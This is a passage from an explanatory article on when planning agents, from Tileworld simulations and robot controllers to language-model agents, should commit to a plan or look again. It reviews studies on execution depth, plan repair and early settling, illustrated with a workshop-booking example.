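| Half the price | No | Change halls | The agent misses a better plan |
| €50 cheaper | Yes | Keep the hall | The agent wastes time |
| €50 cheaper | No | Keep the hall | The agent saves time |

A more sensitive override catches more improvements but also triggers more wasted reviews. Even the half-price hall may not justify a review, because the agent could use the time for something else.

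The override also has to take much less computation than deliberation. Otherwise, as Cariani points out in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, the agent could deliberate about everything. A test that uses so little computation will sometimes be wrong, and if it always predicted the result of deliberation correctly, the agent would not need to deliberate.

### Bold and cautious agents

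In 1990, Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette built Tileworld, a simulation for comparing such policies. An agent moves around a grid and scores points by pushing tiles into holes, which appear and disappear. In the original version, the agent reconsidered its target only when another hole was worth more by a set margin. Cariani observes that this test works for Tileworld but not for tasks where the options aren't given scores.

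In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested an agent in a simpler Tileworld, where it had no tiles to push and scored by reaching a hole. They compared three policies that differed in execution depth, the number of steps the agent took before planning again. Bold agents carried out the whole plan before replanning, cautious agents replanned after every step, and a group in between replanned after four. Kinny and Georgeff also varied how long the agent took to make a plan and how fast the world changed. They scored each agent by the share of available points it won.

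Caution adds a lot of time when planning is slow. The table shows how long an agent would take to reach a hole eight steps away if the hole doesn't move and each step takes one unit of time.

| Time to make a plan | Bold | Replans every four steps | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 10 | 12 | 24 |
| 4 | 12 | 16 | 40 |

Boldness is expensive when the target disappears. If the hole vanishes after three steps, a bold agent walks another five to an empty square.

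In the experiment, bold agents did best when planning was slow, but cautious agents caught up with them when planning took little time and the world changed fast. Cariani's simpler summary is that bold agents win in slow worlds and cautious agents win in very fast ones, but this leaves out planning time. An agent that needs a long time to make each plan can't keep up with a fast world by planning more often.

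Kinny and Georgeff then made one exception for the bold agent, letting it replan when its target vanished. This agent outperformed the more cautious ones in every condition. It didn't walk to empty squares or spend time checking a plan that was still good. At least in this simple world, choosing the right event to watch for helped more than checking more often. In the workshop, the nearest equivalent to a vanished target is the director's message about Vienna, which removes the reason for every remaining step in Lisbon.

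In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the experiment in a richer Tileworld. The agent had more to think about because it also had to refuel and stockpile tiles, and it earned more for filling a hole with tiles of the matching shape. Pollack tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of each combination. The least committed agent stopped to consider every change it noticed, while the most committed one seldom reconsidered anything before finishing its current plan.

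The most committed agent scored higher on average at all eleven rates of change. The difference was not enormous, but it was statistically significant at every rate except the slowest, where scores varied widely from run to run, and the fastest, where both agents failed at nearly everything.

The benefit of commitment rose as the world sped up, then peaked and fell. In a faster world, the agent faces more new options and has less time to consider each, so ignoring most of them helps more. Pollack attributes the later fall to missed opportunities, since picking good tasks matters more when the agent can complete only a few of those available. Beyond a certain point, more commitment stopped helping, and at the other end of the range, less commitment stopped hurting.

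These experiments provide evidence about the time an agent spends thinking, but little about what it loses by reversing a decision. An agent in Tileworld that changes its target loses only the steps it has taken, since it has no deposit to forfeit or guests to inform.

### Reconsidering only when it would change the plan

The bold and cautious agents each kept one policy throughout, because their designers had chosen it in advance. *Intention Reconsideration Reconsidered* (Wooldridge and Parsons, 1998) describes an agent with a separate control function that chooses at each moment between deliberating and acting. *Robots with the Best of Intentions* (Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues, 1999) describes an optimal agent as one that deliberates when, and only when, this will change its intentions.

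In a simulation that illustrates the problem, a robot had to collect potato crisps from two rooms, A and B, in a food factory. When the robot found the main door to room A closed, its navigation system worked out another route through a cluttered corridor. This route scored only 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. After a short delay to let the navigation system fix the problem by itself, a higher-level program reconsidered the order of the rooms and sent the robot to B first. The door to A was still closed when the robot returned. The program reconsidered again but had no alternative left, so it kept room A as the goal and the robot took the corridor.

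By the one-sentence ideal, the second review was a waste. But the program had to carry out the review to learn that nothing would change. In practice, then, an agent can only estimate whether deliberation will be useful. The ideal also leaves out Bratman's point that a change may not be worth the effort of finding it. Bernanke's rule for when to wait, applied to reviews, takes account of both. The agent should review a choice only if

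chance that a review would change the choice × average gain from the change > cost of the review.

If checking other halls costs €20 in staff time and has a 5 per cent chance of saving €300, the expected gain is €15. That is less than the cost, so the agent should carry on without checking. If the agent then learns by email that the booked hall may close, the chance of changing halls might rise to 50 per cent and the expected gain to €150 or more, so the agent should check.

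Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, built an agent on this principle. They treated deliberation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in what the agent does next, minus the time it takes. Computing that value exactly would itself take too long, so their Tileworld agent used a rough substitute. It continued towards its target if

distance to the target < average distance to a square on the grid ÷ estimated number of new holes.

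The estimate covers holes that have appeared since the agent last deliberated. Suppose the average distance is 12 steps. With one new hole, the agent continues if its target is less than 12 steps away. With four, it deliberates again if its target is 3 or more steps away, because one of the new holes is probably closer.

Schut and Wooldridge compared this adaptive agent with a bold one and a cautious one in worlds whose speed ranged from 1 (nearly static) to 80 (very fast), running each condition 25 times. When planning took no time, the bold agent outperformed the cautious one up to a speed of about 28, after which the cautious agent was better. The adaptive agent outperformed both at every speed. When making a plan took four time steps, the cautious agent did worst, and the adaptive agent scored about the same as the bold one but made far fewer moves. Extra moves do no harm in Tileworld,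 but an agent that makes payments and sends emails would have less to undo if it did the same job with fewer actions.

The adaptive agent committed less as the world sped up, which makes sense. It also committed less when planning took longer, although slow planning had favoured bold agents in 1991. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more happens while the agent is making a long plan, so it has more reason to look again soon. Their formula may also contribute, because it counts the holes that appear during planning but includes no separate penalty for planning time. Slow planning therefore makes another review look more worthwhile, with no added penalty for the time it takes.

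The adaptive agent has another advantage that real agents usually lack. Its designers gave it the rate at which holes appear, and that rate never changed. The workshop agent doesn't know how often directors change their minds. It could start with a guess and adjust it, and Schut and Wooldridge planned to have their agent learn the rates.

Cariani has more basic objections. The formula ignores how much each hole is worth and how close the new ones are, so it's doubtful that the formula estimates the value of deliberation at all. In Cariani's view, the agent is applying a simple test to its surroundings rather than reasoning about its own reasoning, and a better test might look nothing like a calculation of expected value. Cariani would also call the bold agents "stubborn", since never changing a plan isn't especially bold.

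Cariani proposes instead that an agent reconsider whenever a conflicting option is good enough in a single respect that takes almost no effort to check. For the workshop agent, this could be the price of a hall, which it can read straight from the offer. It would reconsider its booking if another hall were €1,000 cheaper, without first working out which hall was better overall. The test is easy and works for many kinds of task, but somebody has to choose which respects the agent checks. An agent that checks only price and distance will ignore an offer from a hall with a lift, even if the hall it has booked is up two flights of stairs and one of the guests uses a wheelchair.

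## How many steps to take before looking again

An agent can reconsider a choice only when it looks at the world again. The bold and cautious agents in Tileworld differed in execution depth, the number of actions they took between looks. A robot has to decide many times a second how many actions to take before looking again, and a language-model agent has to decide this whenever it could make one tool call or several.

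### Planning far ahead and acting briefly

Engineers often steer robots by receding-horizon control, also known as model predictive control. The controller repeats four steps:

1. Measure where the robot is and what surrounds it.
2. Plan a fixed number of actions ahead, using a model of what each action will do.
3. Carry out only the first few.
4. Drop the rest of the plan and return to step 1.

Suppose a delivery robot in a corridor plans eight steps ahead and takes two at a time.

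| Round | Plans steps | Takes steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | 1–2 |
| 2 | 3–10 | 3–4 |
| 3 | 5–12 | 5–6 |
| 4 | 7–14 | 7–8 |

The end of the plan recedes as the robot advances, which gives the method its name. The robot plans step 7 four times before taking it. If someone parks a trolley there during round 2, the robot sees it at the start of round 3 and plans a way around. A robot that took all eight steps without looking would hit the trolley.

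The robot needs the later steps of its plan to choose the next two well. If it planned only two steps ahead, it might turn into a side corridor that ends at a locked door. Planning far ahead commits it to very little, because it can freely change step 7 until it gets there. The workshop agent could work the same way, planning all forty steps but booking only what the next few require.

Robot engineers call the length of the plan the prediction horizon and the execution depth the execution horizon. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, point out that model predictive control works best when the robot replans as fast as it can. But robots that learn by copying people often do better when they act for longer before looking again.

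### Why learned robots act in chunks

In imitation learning, a robot uses recordings of people doing a task to learn a policy, which is a program that turns camera images into movements. A system called ACT popularised action chunking in 2023. With action chunking, the policy predicts several actions at once, then carries out some or all of them before looking again. The robot may act for as long as a second without looking.

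Longer chunks give smoother motion, because two chunks that the policy predicts separately may not join up, which makes the robot jerk from one to the other. But a robot reacts slowly during a long chunk. In *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm pick a red cube off a conveyor belt that moved at up to 5 centimetres a second. At the top speed, a robot that takes 20 actions a second carries out 20 actions while the cube travels 5 centimetres, but only five while it travels 1.25 centimetres.

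On many tasks, success first rises with execution depth and then falls. Slow reactions can easily explain the fall. Zeng and colleagues investigated why success is also low at very short depths, even in simulations where the robot can compute a new chunk instantly.

They blame the robot's short memory. Most of these policies see only the last one or two camera frames, but the people they copy remember much more. If a person pauses before gripping a table leg, a robot that copies the pause can't tell from two frames how long it has been waiting. Some of the robots in the study hovered over the leg, repeatedly lining up without picking it up. In a simulated kitchen, a robot headed for the light switch, changed course towards a knob, and collided with something. A longer chunk prevents this by carrying the robot through to the end of one movement.

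To test this explanation, Zeng and colleagues replaced the human demonstrations with those of a program whose actions depended only on the latest frames. Success then fell almost steadily as depth increased, and a depth of one was best. When they gave the program human-like habits, such as pauses of hidden length, success again rose and then fell as depth increased.

When the robots had more memory, they did best by looking more often. On a furniture-assembly task, increasing memory from 2 frames to 16 or 20 lowered the best number of actions between looks from 6 to 1 or 2. With 1,000 demonstrations, robots with a long memory that looked often succeeded 93.2 per cent of the time, against 90.6 per cent for the best robots with a short memory. Two real robots, one tipping a single pill from a bottle and the other sliding paper into a tight bag, also did best with 2 actions between looks instead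 of 8 once they had more memory.

A competing explanation is that chunking limits compounding errors. A small mistake puts the robot in a position it never saw in training, where it makes a bigger one, and making fewer decisions gives this fewer chances to happen. *Dynamic Execution Horizon Prediction for Chunk-based Robot Policies* (2026) cites theory and experiments that support this view. Zeng and colleagues found the effect with only 100 demonstrations, when a depth of 4 was best even with the simplest teacher. With 200 or more, the effect mattered much less than memory, though they tested this on only one task.

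The robot that veers between a switch and a knob resembles an agent that keeps changing its mind between Lisbon and Vienna. Both would stop dithering if they acted for longer before looking again, or if they remembered why they made their choice. If language-model agents are similar, an agent with a good record of its reasons can look often without dithering.

### Adapting the length of a chunk

A robot can also vary its execution depth as it works. The method in *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) has the robot act for longer while its hand moves through open space and look sooner when it grasps or places something. Other methods choose the depth by the speed of the planned motion, how uncertain the policy is, or how well successive predictions agree. *ChunkTrust* (2026) describes a method that also learns during a task which depths have been working. *PACE* (Phase-Aware Chunk Execution, 2026)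 uses the speed of the planned motion, which raised success on a benchmark of 50 robot tasks from 57.8 per cent with the best fixed depth to 64.2 per cent.

Uncertainty is a poor guide to when a policy should look again. Li, Han and colleagues tested a method that looks again when the policy is unsure which action to take, and it never outperformed the best fixed depth. A policy may be unsure because several actions are equally good, in which case another look won't help it choose. It may also be confident about an object that is about to move. The method also delayed each chunk, because it had to compute several candidates to measure how much they differed.

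Looking more often can even stop a robot from getting started. One version of the policy barely moved the robot during the first few actions of each chunk. If it replanned after those actions, the scene had hardly changed, so it predicted the same slow start and the robot stayed where it was. This version worked best when it took 15 actions before replanning, whereas an earlier version worked best with 5.

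The value of a fresh look also depends on whether the robot can keep moving while it computes its next actions. When it had to stop and wait for each new chunk, it succeeded in only 20 per cent of trials at a depth of 10. Methods that computed the next chunk while the robot was moving succeeded in 60 to 75 per cent. In Li, Han and colleagues' tests, the most successful method also made each chunk continue smoothly from the last. Each setting had only 15 to 20 trials on the real robot, so small differences between methods mean little.

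In 2025, Black, Galliker and Levine introduced a way to join chunks that makes the start of each new chunk agree with the end of the old one. Zeng and colleagues object that tying new actions to old ones also slows the robot's reactions, so the method has some of the same drawbacks as a longer chunk.

### Repairing a plan or starting again

An agent that replans often may keep producing plans that are equally good but quite different. This makes a robot's movements jerky and confuses people who work with the agent. One remedy is to repair the old plan, changing only what no longer works.

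*The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (2014) traces repair back to STRIPS, a robot planner from 1972 that tried to return to its original plan after a failure. In 2006, Maria Fox and colleagues proposed comparing repair and replanning by plan stability, which measures how much a new plan differs from the one it replaces. A simple version counts the actions that appear in only one of the two plans, and a lower count means a more stable plan. According to *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026), Fox and colleagues showed that repair preserves far more of a plan. They argued that this is valuable because observers and other agents rely on the plan.

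*When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (2026) reports a test of travel planning in which an attraction on the itinerary closed. A planner that started from the old itinerary kept 81 per cent of it, while one that started from nothing kept 35 per cent. But in another comparison in the same study, starting from the old plan kept 68 per cent and starting afresh kept 67 per cent, with a slightly smaller loss of quality.

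Should an agent ever keep a repaired plan when it knows of a better one? Suppose an agent has sent the plan for a workshop in Lisbon to the director and the speakers, but the hall floods before the agent has signed for it or bought any tickets. The agent could sign for another hall in Lisbon, or move the workshop to a hall in Vienna, which would save €300.

| New plan | Actions that change | Difference from the old plan | Saving |
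|---|---|---|---|
| Another hall in Lisbon | Hall | 2 (one removed, one added) | €0 |
| A hall in Vienna | Hall, tickets | 4 (two removed, two added) | €300 |

Switching to Vienna adds 2 to the difference and saves €300, so the agent should stay with Lisbon if each unit of difference causes more than €150 of trouble for the people who have read the plan. This threshold doesn't depend on how long planning takes, so the agent may be right to keep the worse plan even if replanning takes no time. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* derives a general threshold of this kind and notes that it matters more as language models make replanning easier.

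Here the agent hasn't used any resources yet, so reversing course would disrupt only the other people relying on the plan. An agent that repairs the plan can therefore look again often without disrupting everyone each time.

### Spending a limited number of looks

Every time a language-model agent looks and replans, it has to run a large model again. *PACE* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies how an agent should use a limited number of these decisions. (This PACE is unrelated to the robot method of the same name.) The agent may replan at most K times in a task. Each time, it predicts eight actions and chooses whether to carry out the first 1, 2, 4 or 8 before looking again. Each decision counts once toward the limit, however many actions the agent carries out, and the agent fails if it runs out of decisions before finishing the task.

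Their main proposition says when varying the depth is better than any fixed depth. Take the best fixed depth, and suppose the agent sometimes reaches a situation in which another depth would give it a better chance of success. Let ρ be the probability of reaching that situation, and Δ the improvement in the chance of success from changing the depth there. An agent that changes depth only in that situation, and otherwise acts as before, gains

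ρ × Δ.

If a fifth of games reach a risky move, for example, and looking right after it raises the chance of winning from 30 to 60 per cent, the agent's overall win rate rises by 6 percentage points. Δ must include any harm from having fewer decisions left later. The proof is standard, and Li, Yang and colleagues don't claim that training will find the better policy. But it shows that one such situation is enough for a policy to outperform a fixed depth.

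Their example comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them back. An agent that always planned four moves before looking again miscounted the squares and chose three moves left and one up. The third move permanently trapped a box in a corner, and the fourth ran into a wall. The puzzle had been solvable in ten moves, but the agent used its five remaining decisions on a position that had no solution. An agent that could vary how many moves it planned looked again after the single risky push, then took longer runs of safe moves and solved the same puzzle in four decisions.

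Looking after every move would not have worked either. Each Sokoban agent had six decisions, so an agent with a depth of 1 could make only six moves.

Li, Yang and colleagues trained a small model to choose both its actions and its depth. They tested it on two puzzles and two text simulations, one of household tasks (ALFWorld) and one of school science experiments (ScienceWorld). They compared it with the same model at every fixed depth from 1 to 8, picking the best fixed depth for each test in hindsight.

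| Test | Best fixed depth | Success at that depth | Success with PACE | Gain in points, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding Puzzle | 3 | 45.3% | 60.9% | 15.6 |
| Sokoban | 8 | 32.8% | 35.9% | 3.1 |
| ALFWorld, familiar rooms | 4 or 7 | 45.7% | 54.3% | 8.6 |
| ALFWorld, new rooms | 7 or 8 | 38.5% | 48.7% | 10.3 |
| ScienceWorld, short | 6 | 34.8% | 44.9% | 10.1 |
| ScienceWorld, medium | 5 or 7 | 58.2% | 69.1% | 10.9 |
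| ScienceWorld, long | 8 | 44.3% | 57.4% | 13.1 |

PACE also used fewer decisions on average in all seven tests. On Sokoban the gain in success is small, and the model had already reached 34.4 per cent at its best fixed depth before its final stage of training. But PACE took only 30.1 moves per game there, instead of 40.4. Rules for looking again when the model was uncertain beat the best fixed depth in only one of the seven tests, and they had also failed on the conveyor belt.

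PACE didn't look often on the medium-length science tasks. It chose a depth of 8 in 83 per cent of its decisions, yet its success rate was 20 percentage points higher than that of the same model with depth fixed at 8. An early look may have been valuable in the other 17 per cent, though the experiment doesn't show which of those decisions accounted for the improvement.

In one science task, an earlier look could have kept a model from answering before it had a test result. The model had to test whether an apricot conducts electricity and give its answer by putting the apricot in one of two boxes. In a single chunk of eight actions, it tried to build a circuit, looked at the light bulb and put the apricot in the box for conductors. Every attempt to connect a wire had failed, but the model got this feedback only after it had answered. The task ended when the model had used three of its 18 decisions.

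Just asking a model to choose its own depth is less reliable. Li, Yang and colleagues tried this with several models that hadn't been trained to do it, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra. On Sokoban, GPT-5.6-Terra succeeded 57.8 per cent of the time when it chose its own depth, against 43.8 per cent at the best of four fixed depths. On the short science tasks, choosing its own depth reduced its success rate from 58.2 to 46.3 per cent.

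### Guessing what the agent can't see

An agent that can't see its whole environment has to decide how far to plan beyond what it knows. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared two designs. A conservative agent relies only on facts it has been given or has observed. It plans as far as those facts allow, perhaps into the next unexplored room, and then plans again. An aggressive agent guesses the missing facts, plans all the way to the goal, and replans only when the environment rejects an action.

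Huang and colleagues tested both designs in two simulated domains. In Coin Collector, the agent knows which of nine rooms holds a coin but not how the rooms connect. In a version of ALFWorld, it has to move an object between rooms without knowing the layout or where anything is. They ran DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B on 100 problems in each domain, except that they ran Gemini on only ten of the ALFWorld problems.

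In some Coin Collector runs, the aggressive agent also received priors, which are statements about what is likely, such as that room 2 is directly east of room 1 in 86 per cent of cases. A hybrid agent began aggressively and turned conservative after a set number of failures. These are the averages across the three models when each wrote its plans directly:

| Design | Problems solved | Model calls per problem | Failed attempts per problem |
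|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 100% | 4.37 | 0.04 |
| Aggressive, no priors | 99% | 3.79 | 2.80 |
| Aggressive, with priors | 100% | 2.53 | 1.53 |
| Hybrid, with priors | 100% | 2.87 | 1.05 |

All four solved almost every problem. With priors, the aggressive agent needed about 40 per cent fewer model calls than the conservative one. Without priors, it saved few calls and failed far more often, because most of its guesses were wrong.

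Which design is best depends on how much a failed action costs. In the table, the aggressive agent with priors saves 1.84 calls but adds 1.49 failures, so it does better than the conservative agent only if a failure does less harm than about 1.2 model calls cost. Without priors, the limit is about 0.2. Including the hybrid gives three ranges:

| Harm from one failure, measured in model calls | Best design |
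|---|---|
| Less than 0.7 | Aggressive, with priors |
| 0.7 to 1.5 | Hybrid, with priors |
| More than 1.5 | Conservative |

In Coin Collector, a failure only means the agent tried a door that wasn't there. Paying a deposit on the wrong hall costs far more than another model call, so on these figures an agent should be conservative about deposits.

The test also favoured the aggressive design. The researchers calculated the priors from the test problems themselves, so a connection listed at 86 per cent was present in 86 per cent of the problems. An agent's guesses about real halls and speakers won't be so accurate. The conservative agents never received the priors, so part of the saving may come from having better information rather than from committing to it.

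Wrong priors could do a lot of damage, because the models tended to treat likely facts as certain. In a second version of the experiment, the model described the environment in a formal language and a conventional planning program worked out the route. The more probable a connection was, the more likely the models were to write it into the description as a fact. Gemini also contradicted connections it had already been given or observed more often with priors (0.79 times per problem) than without them (0.47).

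The household tasks came without priors, so the models had to use common sense about where things are usually kept. When they wrote plans directly, DeepSeek and Qwen needed about a third fewer calls with the aggressive design and again failed more often. In the formal versions, DeepSeek did better with the aggressive design, solving 75 per cent of the household problems compared with 63 per cent with the conservative one, while Qwen did slightly worse, solving 26 per cent compared with 30 per cent. At least in Coin Collector, many of DeepSeek's conservative failures occurred because the model failed to update its own location, which had nothing to do with commitment. Huang and colleagues recommend the conservative design where failures are costly or good priors are lacking, but they haven't tested this advice outside simulations.

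### When one plan is enough

For some tasks, an agent can plan everything at the start and look again only if something fails. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, tested this on questions that an agent answers by looking things up. For example, "Which company has more employees: Google or the parent company of Instagram?" takes four tool calls. The agent finds Google's employee count, finds Instagram's parent company, finds that company's employee count, and compares the two.

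Otani and colleagues ran two agents with four models on five sets of questions, three times each. One agent planned all its calls in advance and made a new plan only when a call returned no valid result. The other chose each call after reading the result of the previous one.

Accuracy was similar in most cases. In 17 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the two agents were within 4 percentage points of each other. The other three differed more:

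| Model and question set | Whole plan | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash on GrailQA | 84.5% | 69.1% |
| Gemini-3-Flash on GraphQ | 74.9% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-235B on HotpotQA | 51.7% | 61.5% |

GrailQA and GraphQ contain questions about a structured database, while HotpotQA contains questions about Wikipedia articles. On HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini also did slightly but significantly better when working step by step, so the two approaches don't always perform equally well.

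Otani and colleagues report that planning everything in advance used two to three times fewer tokens, the small units of text that models read and write, than planning step by step. The saving ranged from 1.3 to 4.7 times and was almost entirely in what the models read, because a step-by-step agent has to reread the instructions and the list of tools before every call. Three of the four models wrote more when they planned in advance, and GPT-5-mini wrote less.

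Gemini may do poorly when working step by step because it repeats itself. On GrailQA, it repeated a call word for word in 29 per cent of questions when working this way, against 2 per cent when it planned in advance. When Otani and colleagues made the Wikipedia search less helpful, the figures were 67 and 14 per cent. They suspect that having to write a whole new plan leads the model to rethink its approach instead of repeating a failed search. The robot that never got going on the conveyor belt also looked often and kept choosing the same action.

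These tasks are unusually well suited to planning every step in advance, because the question determines most of the steps, a failed search does no harm, and an empty result is easy to notice. But a search that returns the wrong company's figure wouldn't trigger a new plan, because it looks like a success. Otani and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-defined tasks like these, and expect step-by-step planning to remain better for exploration.

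### What decides the right depth

The studies seem to disagree about how often an agent should look, but they tested this under different conditions. The best number of steps between looks depends on how much the agent can learn by looking, how quickly errors build up between looks, and how much harm a wrong action does. As with reviewing a plan, looking is worthwhile only if the harm it is expected to prevent outweighs the effort it takes.

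The longer an agent has acted without looking, the more likely it is that looking will change its next action, because more has had time to go wrong. If each step goes as expected 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all eight steps in a run go as expected only 66 per cent of the time. Long runs were even less reliable than in this calculation in the puzzles that Li, Yang and colleagues used, because the model had to plan each move from its own prediction of the previous moves' results, so one miscount spoiled every move after it.

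To see how harm changes the best number of steps between looks, suppose that once a step goes wrong, every further action before the next look is wrong. The table gives the average loss per step for an agent whose steps go as expected 95 per cent of the time, counting one look as a loss of 1.

| Harm from each wrong action | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 8 | Best depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
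| 1 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 8 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.71 | 2 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 7.50 | 15.98 | 1 |

The agent is equally reliable in every row, but the best depth falls from 8 to 1 as wrong actions become more harmful. For a more reliable agent, whose steps each go as expected 99 per cent of the time, the best depth is 4 instead of 2 when a wrong action does 10 units of harm.

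A database search belongs near the top of the table because a wrong one wastes little time. A wrong turn in Coin Collector also wastes little time, but an agent without priors guesses wrongly so often that it gains little by planning ahead. The robot at the conveyor belt can look again with almost no delay if it computes its next chunk of actions while moving, but this only helps if its policy responds to what it sees.

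Sokoban doesn't fit in any single row, since most of its moves are harmless but a few make the puzzle unsolvable. Most long tasks are probably similar. The workshop agent can request four quotes at once, because an unnecessary quote harms nobody. Before it pays the €3,000 deposit, it should look again, even if it looked only a few steps ago. It should check its messages as well as the hall's website, because the website won't show whether the director has changed her mind.

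## When language-model agents settle too early or let go too easily

Reviewing an earlier choice helps an agent only if it acts on what it finds. A language-model agent rereads the record of its early choices before each step, which can lead it to keep a poor choice long after it could have found a better one. It can also make the opposite mistake and lose track of a decision it had good reason to keep.

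### How the first choice steers the rest

Suppose the workshop agent starts by searching for the cheapest conference city in Europe. The results are about prices, so it compares cities by price and then looks for halls only in the cheapest one. Each step is sensible given what the agent has found so far, but its first search steered the later ones toward price, so it never learns that most of the speakers live near Vienna.

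Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, measured how soon repeated runs of the same task diverge. Four models each answered 200 HotpotQA questions ten times. With Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model, the runs had diverged by the second step on 50.5 per cent of questions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, the figure was only 4 to 6 per cent. Mehta concludes that the first search largely determines the rest of the run, but didn't test this by changing the first search. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found a similar pattern in six models, with 60 per cent of first differences between runs occurring within the first two tool calls. Ambiguous instructions caused more of the inconsistency than the choice of model did.

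An agent can be consistently wrong because it makes the same early mistake on every run. Such mistakes accounted for 61 per cent of Claude's errors in Mehta's tests and 25 per cent of Llama's. Taking a majority vote over three runs therefore raised accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised it by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but left 38 to 46 per cent of questions unanswered.

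The record also preserves errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes self-conditioning, in which a model that reads its own past mistakes makes more of them. Asking the model to check its work did not fully solve this. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), larger models have the same problem, but it disappears when a model reasons at length before each answer.

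Even when agents reason at length, however, they tend to settle on an action well before they finish. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers interrupted models at many points in their reasoning and made them choose an action. The preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through. When a model also stated its choice in words, it nearly always did so later, typically by about 500 tokens. Someone reading the reasoning to see what an agent will do may therefore find out well after the agent has settled.

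### Choosing the best-looking next step

A greedy policy always takes the action with the best immediate score. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that step-by-step reasoning makes an agent greedy, because the agent picks the next step that seems most plausible without working out where it leads.

A greedy agent, which always takes the action that looks best now, can provably miss a reward of any size. Suppose action *a* looks slightly better than action *b*, but *a* leads to no reward and *b* leads to a reward of M one step later. The greedy agent picks *a* and gets nothing, however large M is. Beam search can help by keeping several partial plans instead of one, but a search that keeps eight will still discard *b* if nine useless actions look better. Looking one step ahead finds this reward but would miss one that lies further away. These are worst cases,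 so the proofs don't show how often real agents fail like this.

Wang and colleagues tested an agent on three sets of questions (CWQ, WebQSP and GrailQA) that it answers by following links in a database of facts, for example from a film to its director to the director's birthplace. They gave the agent a section of the database that always contained a path to the answer, so missing information couldn't explain a failure. They also identified traps, which are first steps that score well immediately but lead away from the answer or make the path much longer.

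| Method | Chose a trap first | Average step of first error | Still reached the answer after an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search (eight plans) | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Lookahead (two steps) | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

Before each action, FLARE simulates 16 possible continuations of up to three steps, and a language model judges how well each one turns out. FLARE rates each possible next action by the continuations that begin with it, carries out the highest-rated action, and then plans again. Like a robot under receding-horizon control, it plans several steps but commits only to the next one.

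Beam search chose more traps than the greedy agent because it ranks plans by adding up the same immediate scores. The 55.6 per cent is also a poor guide to ordinary work, since Wang and colleagues picked the traps partly because they scored well on the measure the greedy agent uses. Forcing the first step was a better test. All the methods did about equally well after a good first step, and all failed after a trap. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's results on CWQ, where beam search began with a trap 72 per cent of the time but answered 63 per cent of the questions correctly on average. Either the trap rate covers only some of the questions, or many traps only delayed the right answer.

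On 200 simulated household tasks in ALFWorld, an ordinary step-by-step agent succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. An agent that searched ahead and then committed to a whole plan succeeded 73.5 per cent of the time, and FLARE, which searches ahead but limits its commitment, succeeded 77.8 per cent. Limited commitment therefore seems to help beyond lookahead alone, but a model trained on long tasks reached 77.4 per cent without FLARE's search. All the models were old by late 2026, and newer ones may plan better without help.

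FLARE's remaining failures came mostly from looping or stopping too soon. It also needs a way to simulate what each action will do. The workshop agent can't simulate a speaker's answer to an invitation, but before paying a deposit it can work out what it would lose if the director changed the city.

### Can anyone tell that an agent has settled?

A language model converts the text it reads into long lists of numbers, called hidden states, and uses them to produce its next words. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked for signs in the hidden states that an agent had settled. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on 100 HotpotQA questions, ten times each, and measured how similar the hidden states were across the runs at the same step. They call the convergence of these states representational commitment.

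Mehta and Datta then compared the similarity of hidden states with how much the number of steps varied between runs. Across the 94 questions they could analyse, those with more similar hidden states at step 4 tended to vary less in step count (r = −0.35). Similarity accounted for about 12 per cent of the differences in this variability (r² = 0.12). They found the same tendency in two other models and on a second set of questions.

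Much of the link arises because runs that retrieve the same documents have similar hidden states and behave similarly. Overlap in retrieved text predicted variability (r = −0.63) better than hidden states did, and the link with hidden states nearly disappeared once Mehta and Datta controlled for this overlap. The link was also absent on hard questions (r = −0.02), where a warning would be most useful.

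Hidden states also didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Their average similarity was 0.90 on questions the agent usually got right and 0.93 on those where it kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The measure shows that an agent's behaviour has become stable, but not that it settled too soon. Showing that would require seeing an agent settle and then ignore evidence that should have changed its course, which Mehta and Datta did not observe.

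Mehta and Datta also told the agent at step 3 to commit to a strategy. Its runs varied 28 per cent less than those of an agent that received neutral text of the same length. But the neutral text may have made runs more variable, and the 15 per cent reduction relative to an agent given neither text was not statistically significant. Accuracy did not improve. It was 90.8 per cent with the instruction, 90.2 per cent with the neutral text and 92.3 per cent with neither. They advise against using the instruction generally, because it can reinforce a wrong interpretation, and suggest using the hidden states to decide which tasks need more runs or a human review.

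### Sticking with the wrong helper

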